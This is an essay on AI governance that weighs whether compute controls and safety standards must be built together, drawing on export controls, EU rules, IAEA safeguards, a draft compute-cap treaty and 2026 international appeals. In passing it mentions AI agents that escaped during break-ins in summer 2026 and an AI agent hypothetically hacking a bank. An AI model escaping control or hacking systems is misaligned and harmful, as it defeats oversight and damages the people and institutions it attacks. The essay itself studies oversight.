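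Governments also can't test everything in depth. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. More than 100 models may exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, and each may have several versions. Government testers could therefore concentrate on the most capable models and on risks that require classified knowledge, such as biological weapons, and leave most routine checks to auditors. They could also write and hold the secret test questions, so that developers couldn't train their models on them and every auditor could apply the same pass criterion.

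## Whether compute controls and standards must be built together

The argument for developing compute controls and safety standards in parallel has four steps:

1. Compute controls can stop a training run, but they give officials no grounds for deciding which runs to allow.
2. Standards without independent evidence depend on what developers report about themselves.
3. Compute controls and standards both take years to build.
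4. Control of compute may weaken during those years, so a government that finishes one before starting the other may be too late.

Most supporters defend only part of this argument. Sastry and colleagues accept the first step, writing that governance of compute "is not the whole story of AI governance". UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a version of the second in September 2026, when he warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Samar Ansari's review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports the last two steps as they apply to hardware.

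Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closer to arguing that compute controls and standards must be built together. In its plan, an international agency and its member states agree on limits on computation. "In parallel", countries "may" develop standards for models that are above a lower threshold but within the limit. Since "may" makes the standards optional, the limit is still the more urgent task in this plan.

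### How well each step holds up

The first step of the argument holds for a licensing system, in which officials allow some large training runs and refuse others. They need a reason for each decision, and the size of the run is rarely a good enough one. The step does not hold for a ban on every run above a size limit, because officials then need no reason beyond the run's size.

The second step is only partly true. An outside tester can examine a declared model without any information about chips, but can't examine an undeclared one. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 chips for a year at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, about 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. It submits three models for testing and attributes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to those models, its experiments and its customers. The other 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have trained a fourth model above California's threshold. This gap would show up in chip records but not in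 the test results.

Standards can also be enforced by means other than compute. The European Union, for example, can restrict a model's access to its market, which is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers but a much weaker one to a developer that uses its model only internally.

On-chip controls might come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035 if chip companies started in January 2027. Nobody has a comparable estimate for standards. If standards took four years, and governments started on them only once the controls were in wide use, governments would finish them between 2036 and 2039. During those four extra years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 20 to 10,000, assuming it falls tenfold every one to three years.

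However, a rapid fall in the compute needed for a given capability also weakens the argument for working in parallel. If that requirement falls tenfold every year, new on-chip controls will arrive too late to contain today's capabilities, whatever governments do about standards. Parallel work would then help mainly with existing tools, such as cloud records and inspections.

A stronger reason to work on both at once is that engineers have to settle a chip's features before a factory makes it. If a standard requires a developer to prove that it tested the same weights it released, a counter that records only FLOP can't supply that proof, but a trusted execution environment might. This is a protected area of a chip that can sign statements about the work done inside it, for example that a particular safety test gave a particular result. Nvidia's H100 has one, but Ansari reported in April 2026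 that such systems did not yet work across several AI chips. Standards writers therefore need to tell chip designers soon what kinds of evidence they will want, even if they have not yet chosen the tests.

### Matching rules to evidence

The table takes four rules that a government might adopt and shows how someone could check each one.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Tools that supply it | Readiness |
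|---|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Number of chips, hours of use and the customer's identity | Cloud billing records, and a chip registry for developers that own their chips | Billing records exist; a registry needs engineering and legal powers |
| No undeclared training | A full account of the work on known chips, and assurance that nobody is hiding others | Inspections, workload classifiers, re-execution and a chip registry | Inspections are ready; classifiers have worked on up to eight chips; nobody has shown re-execution at frontier scale |
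| Evaluate before deployment | Results of a valid test on the weights that the developer releases | Outside testers and a hash of the weights, and later perhaps signed statements from chips | Outside testing happens now, mostly by agreement; signed statements for large models need research |
| Secure the weights | Signs that a capable thief would fail | Break-in attempts by hired experts, access logs and site inspections | Available now, but weak evidence about state-backed thieves |

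Compute monitoring works well for checking the reporting rule and partly for the ban on undeclared training, but it can't check the other two rules. Testing a model takes too little compute to notice. If a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 test answers of 10,000 tokens each, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 hours on a single chip. A meter at a site with 10,000 chips would barely register this, and would not show whether the questions were good. Copying a model's weights requires no training, so a theft would leave the site's compute records almost unchanged.

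Governments can develop security standards without waiting for compute controls. Evaluation standards benefit more from compute controls, because without them a developer could avoid evaluation by not declaring a model.

### Export controls and the European rules

US export controls restrict chips according to who the customer is and where its parent company is based, and set no safety test for the model. Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, calls the chip restrictions of 2022 and 2023 "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" and judges them mostly successful. The United States introduced them without first agreeing on any standard for models, so the argument that compute controls and standards must be built together fails if the only aim is to keep chips from a rival.

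The argument for building compute controls and standards together holds if the aim is safer AI, because the controls treat a harmless translation model and a tool for cyberattacks the same way. They also don't specify a safety result that would justify lifting them, so officials must weigh commercial and strategic interests each time.

The European Union imposes detailed duties on developers but relies on them to report their own compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds the same weakness in Britain, where the government tests models by agreement with their developers. Testing by agreement avoids the use of an outdated threshold, but the government cannot verify compliance if a company stops cooperating.

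The EU could close much of this gap without new chips by requiring compute providers to report their largest customers. But better compute records would not have revealed the AI break-ins of summer 2026, because a count of operations does not show whether an agent escaped.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use with AI. IAEA analysts compare a state's declarations with inspectors' findings and with information from other sources, such as news reports, trade data and other governments. Krawec considers this cross-checking the reason the system works.

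The basic method is bookkeeping. Each facility gives the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material. The agency takes the previous total, adds deliveries, subtracts shipments and compares the result with what inspectors measure. Inspectors could do the same with chips. A site that had 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and shipped out 500 should have 11,500. If inspectors found 11,300, the operator would have to explain the other 200.

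Krawec rates this kind of hardware inventory as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand one. A shared database of public information rates much higher, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's tracker of data centres already does part of this.

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material and sites that states declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had also run a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a nuclear centre they had been visiting. In response, the IAEA strengthened the rules and the inspections together. In 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which participating states declare much more of their nuclear activity and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors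 also began taking swabs to detect traces of enriched uranium.

The wider declarations would have been of little use without the access to check them, and inspectors with wider access needed fuller declarations to compare with what they saw. This is good evidence for developing rules and verification together, but weaker evidence about safety standards, because safeguards are designed only to detect whether a state has diverted material or hidden nuclear work. The IAEA's standards for running reactors safely are separate from its safeguards.

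The comparison with AI also fails in more basic ways:

- **The dangerous amount changes.** The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure depends on physics. The compute needed for a dangerous AI capability falls every year.
- **Copying leaves nothing missing.** A stolen kilogram of plutonium is gone from the store, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place.
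- **Chips keep no residue.** Swabs can reveal enrichment long after it has stopped. Once an operator wipes a chip's memory, inspectors can't tell from the chip which model it trained.

A chip registry could therefore borrow a good deal from nuclear accounting, but a regulator would have to revise the limits far more often.

### A limit in place of safety tests

The most direct challenge to the parallel argument is a treaty that bans large training runs. Miotti (2023) proposed one version in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task until researchers know how to control it. Scher and his co-authors work at the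 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that such a system would probably cause human extinction.

| Training compute | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, using only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for work such as medical technology |

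The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. It would also cover further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Countries would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at the speed used in earlier examples would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so unmonitored groups could not easily complete a banned run.

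Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A low compute limit avoids the need for such a prediction. Governments can also agree on a number more easily than on the meaning of "safe". In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

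Governments could start a halt without a finished safety standard, and anyone convinced that the next large model might be catastrophic should not wait for one. But the draft treaty requires safety judgements once it is in force. Its technical body could pause an approved run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and its director could exempt activities that seemed safe. Without agreed tests, the United States and China would probably disagree about both decisions.

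Governments would also need standards to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a strong research field with years of success at making AI systems pursue their intended goals, and for a consensus that the methods work on much more capable systems. Someone would have to define and measure success. Otherwise the halt might continue after it stopped being useful, or end because one government lost patience. A limit on compute can therefore come first, but developing standards during the halt would give governments a better way to end it.

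The limit would not stay effective on its own either. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection after three years, the limit on unmonitored groups of chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one. They therefore propose restricting research that makes AI training more efficient, and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The research restrictions would be much harder to define and verify than the limit. The draft also depends on political will that Scher and colleagues say does not exist.

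### Early standards, liability and transparency

Starting work on standards early risks choosing poor tests. Companies would train their models to pass them, and regulators might keep them for years because rules are slow to change. For example, a rule based only on written biology tests could have restricted models that gave novices no significant help in the laboratory.

Early standards could also favour large companies. An audit that costs $5 million is 0.05% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 5% for one that spends $100 million. Large companies can more easily spare staff for the committees that write the tests. Regulators can reduce the cost to smaller companies by applying the rules only to the largest developers and by subsidising audits. Large companies' influence on the committees is harder to remove, because they employ many of the people who understand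 the models.

Tests may turn out to be poor, which is a reason to give each test an expiry date and keep it out of the hardware. Chips should perform general functions that could support many rules, such as counting operations and signing records. Regulators could then replace a bad test without replacing the chips.

Liability would let governments avoid choosing a pass criterion. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they and their insurers would have a reason to find good tests themselves. The idea has some political support. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed in November 2026 that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank.

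Lawsuits can't fully compensate for harm that exceeds the company's assets. To decide whether a developer was negligent, courts must also ask what a careful developer would have done, and a good standard would help them answer. Transparency rules are cheaper and can start sooner, but outsiders must still rely on the company's own account unless someone can check it. Both are useful additions to standards, but neither solves the problem of a hidden training run.

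### Concentration of power

Anyone who could stop training runs around the world would have enormous power. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council in charge, and either could veto changes to the limits. Other countries would have to accept the rules without a vote. The two governments would also track chips and monitor researchers, and could use this information against critics or commercial rivals.

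Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that doing nothing would be worse. They write that if a company built a superintelligent system that obeyed the company, control over the most powerful technology might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Guterres made a related point in November 2026, saying that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, according to allAfrica. Scher and colleagues' argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see the treaty as creating a certain concentration of power to prevent a speculative one.

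A narrower system would be easier to defend. Sastry and colleagues recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs, with regular reviews of which hardware is covered and procedural safeguards against abuse. A published standard would also limit abuse. If officials could refuse a training run only if the developer had failed a published test, a court could check whether they had applied the test correctly. Without a standard, the developer would have little basis for an appeal. This is one of the best reasons to develop standards alongside compute controls, and it holds however quickly those controls weaken.

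Mottley wants each country to require, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" that cuts off its access to a company's models in an emergency. This could protect a small state from a faulty online service without giving any government control over the world's chips. It would not stop training in another country or the use of weights already downloaded.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Two international initiatives in November 2026 dealt almost entirely with standards. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and testing methods. They also promise to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard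 format, which would make models easier to compare.

These are promises to write standards. The text contains no test method or pass criterion and, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, sets no shared limits on risk. Developers agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The Paris Call does not mention chips or compute. The closest it comes to a means of control is a promise by developers to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training. These mechanisms are useful in an accident, but the developer would decide when to use them. In a message to a UN summit two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they could sell in a market. That would give governments a way to enforce the principles, but the Call does not require it.

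The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, among them Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The original signatories included the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The signatories therefore had some influence over the supply of compute, but did not commit to using it.

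At the UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted it to include independent oversight, shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

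The appeal could lead to common standards, but so far governments have no text to sign, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Compute came up at the summit mainly as something poorer countries lack. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. This could help more countries test models in their own languages, but it would not help anyone verify what the largest developers are doing.

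An earlier appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes more specific demands. Finland's president published it in September, and the more than 20 leaders behind it want mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In the US that month, President Trump instead brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports.

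Standards and compute controls are being developed at the same time, but mostly in different places. The countries calling for common tests have not proposed a way to find undeclared models. The United States has the most influence over AI chips, but uses it mainly to restrict China. Governments could begin to connect the two by requiring compute providers to report very large customers to whichever body oversees testing. That body could then ask about any customer that has enough chips for a frontier training run but has not submitted a model for evaluation.
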